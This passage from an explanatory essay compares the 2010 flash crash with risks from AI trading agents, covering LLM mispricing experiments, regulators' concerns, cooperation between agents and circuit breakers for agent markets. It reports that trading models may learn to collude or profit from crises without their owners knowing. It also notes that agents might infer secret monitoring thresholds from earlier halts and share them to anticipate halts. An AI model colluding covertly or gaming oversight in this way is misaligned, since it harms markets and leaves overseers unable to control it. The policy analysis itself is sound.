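In another version, every agent received eight comments in each round falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Adding language models now made prices less accurate, and when the models did all the trading, the average error reached five to seven times the baseline. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

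This was a harsh test, because the comments all agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower value. People might have done just as badly, but the experiment had no human group for comparison. It shows that agents can misprice an asset together, but it doesn't reproduce the cascade of 6 May. The simulated market maker always offered to buy and sell within a spread of 0.5%, so the market could not run out of buyers.

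*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* comes closer by feeding decisions measured from language models into a simulated market, to find how many agents it takes for their correlated decisions to cause a crash. It also tests the controls that market rules require. None of the academic trading systems it rated had any of these controls.

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates disappearing buyers. In 500 runs with 100 traders each, market makers cancel their offers once recent volatility passes their individual thresholds. This widens spreads and worsens the fall, until traders who buy after large drops bring about a recovery. The language model only helped choose the settings. The traders follow fixed rules, so they resemble the programs of 2010 more than today's AI agents.

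### What financial authorities expect

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had not yet seen widespread use of autonomous AI trading but thought it plausible in future, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). The online retail broker Robinhood now lets its customers trade through AI agents, according to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* on the blog harbourfrontquant.

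The committee's main concern about trading is that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. It warns that firms may lack the information or incentives to consider the effect on the whole system, which was also true of most traders on 6 May. It cites Jonathan Hall's 2024 argument that a market run by autonomous AI might take in information more efficiently than one run by people but be less resilient to shocks. The results from Ross and colleagues fit that pattern.

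The committee also describes a danger that the programs of 2010 did not pose. A trading model that learns from experience might learn to make crises more likely because they are profitable, without its owner intending or noticing this. But the committee also thinks AI could help firms manage risk better, which might make forced selling in a crisis less likely. It notes that investment managers could offer more customised products too, which might make their clients' positions less alike.

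A year later, a committee of the UK Parliament accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee had recommended AI-specific stress tests, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the criticism in a letter. She wrote that the Bank was running simulations and working with authorities abroad to understand how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

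Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve system but were giving their own views, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that checking each firm's models separately is not enough. They write that financial stability depends on other firms being able to absorb one firm's mistake. If many firms rely on the same AI system, a single fault can affect all of them at once, leaving fewer healthy firms to absorb the losses.

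### Would better values have stopped the crash?

To stop the cascade in 2010, a program would have needed knowledge, a motive and enough capacity to buy. Training an AI agent to care about other people gives it only the motive. Even if all 16 high-frequency traders had cared deeply about the market, they still would not have known one another's holdings, and they had too little capacity to absorb the selling.

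Good values can also favor conflicting actions. An agent that manages retirement savings might sell quickly because it cares about its clients. Its sale would affect the rest of the market in the same way as a selfish one.

The Sell Algorithm is the exception, because it could have helped just by selling more slowly. Its owner, or a more capable agent, might have added a rule to slow the selling out of concern for the market.

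In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that careful agents may lose business to competitors if safety checks make them slower and more expensive. They suggest certifying safe agents so that customers will pay more for them, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

The same paper supports a more optimistic view of groups of agents. AI agents can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly. Some may also be copies of the same model, which could make their aims more compatible.

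AI agents that could reveal their holdings and make binding promises might have solved problems that the trading programs of 2010 could not. Each of 16 such agents could offer to buy 2,100 contracts, but only if the other 15 did the same. Together they would cover almost the whole gap between fundamental selling and buying, and none would risk being the only buyer. They could also promise not to sell for a minute after a sharp fall.

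The agents might not need to reveal their holdings to competitors. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a hypothetical agent that collects information from many others and sells summaries of the wider situation. Such an agent could report that most market makers were close to their holding limits without naming any of them.

This kind of cooperation faces several obstacles. An agent close to its limit has a reason to hide it, because others could profit by selling first. A promise not to sell is worth little unless something enforces it. Sharing information might also make the agents' errors more alike. And the firms would still need enough money and a willingness to risk it.

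Competitors can also use an agreement about when to buy or sell to manipulate prices. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends looking for collusion between agents, and the Bank of England's committee worries that AI trading models may learn to collude without their managers knowing. A rule strict enough to prevent collusion could also prevent a rescue. An exchange or regulator could allow rescues by setting the terms in advance, but the agents would then depend on an outside institution, much as traders depended on the exchange in 2010.

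How often agents cooperate also depends on the model they use. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which agents repeatedly chose between helping one another and acting selfishly, and successful strategies passed to later generations. Agents using Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Those using GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while those using Gemini were often below 60%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Hammond and colleagues consider it largely unknown whether agents with similar training can predict each other well enough to cooperate or collude.

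### Halts in markets made of agents

If agents cannot reliably restrain themselves, the system they use could restrain them. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers for agent markets, with responses of increasing severity. A mild response would raise fees or limit requests from unusually active agents. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Staff or automated systems would then investigate, and the market would fully reopen once they had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

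*Virtual Agent Economies* describes supervisors fast enough to use such powers. Automated overseers would watch for fraud or danger to the system, and a second automated group could place temporary holds on accounts or transactions. People would review only the hardest or most important cases. Hammond and colleagues similarly suggest forced pauses, or a return to agents' earlier strategies, when behaviour passes certain thresholds.

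Waiting for a diagnosis before reopening would be a significant change from Stop Logic, which reopened the E-mini after five seconds without one. Investigators needed months to explain the 2010 crash. A market of agents might have better records, but requiring a full explanation could still keep it closed for a long time.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also suggests a very small tax on interactions between agents. A fee of a hundredth of a cent would be negligible for somebody booking a hotel, but an agent that sent ten million requests would pay $1,000. The paper acknowledges that such taxes have risks, and Canada's charge on share traders' messages made small trades slightly more expensive.

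Traders may rush to act before a halt they can see coming. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes keeping monitoring details secret from agents, which should make halts harder to anticipate. Capable agents might still infer the thresholds from earlier halts, especially if they shared what they learned.

All these proposals need a signal that something is wrong. In 2010 that signal was the public price, a single number that everyone could see. It changed within moments of each trade, and people knew from long experience how far it normally moved. Stop Logic could work without identifying the cause of the crash because it could calculate how far the price was about to fall.

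Many groups of agents would have no such number. Agents might summarise documents for one another, manage computer systems or answer customers, and no price would collapse if their work began to go wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for sudden increases in transactions, a group of agents taking over an unusual amount of resources, and new software tools appearing at a high rate. These signs measure activity more than harm, and heavy message traffic was a poor guide to danger in the E-mini.

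The repeatedly rewritten news articles show how a failure can go unnoticed, since each version might read well while containing fewer of the original facts. Hammond and colleagues could measure the decline only because they had prepared ten questions about each article beforehand. Agents doing similar work would need the same kind of check, with correct answers from outside the group, and someone would have to decide how many wrong answers should stop the work.

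A halt also has to reach all the agents involved. The E-mini traded on one system, which could stop every trade at once, but agents may work across many companies' systems and continue on some when others pause. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agent markets to have controlled connections to the outside world. They admit that these controls would limit the agents' usefulness, since agents create economic value only if their work can affect the outside world.
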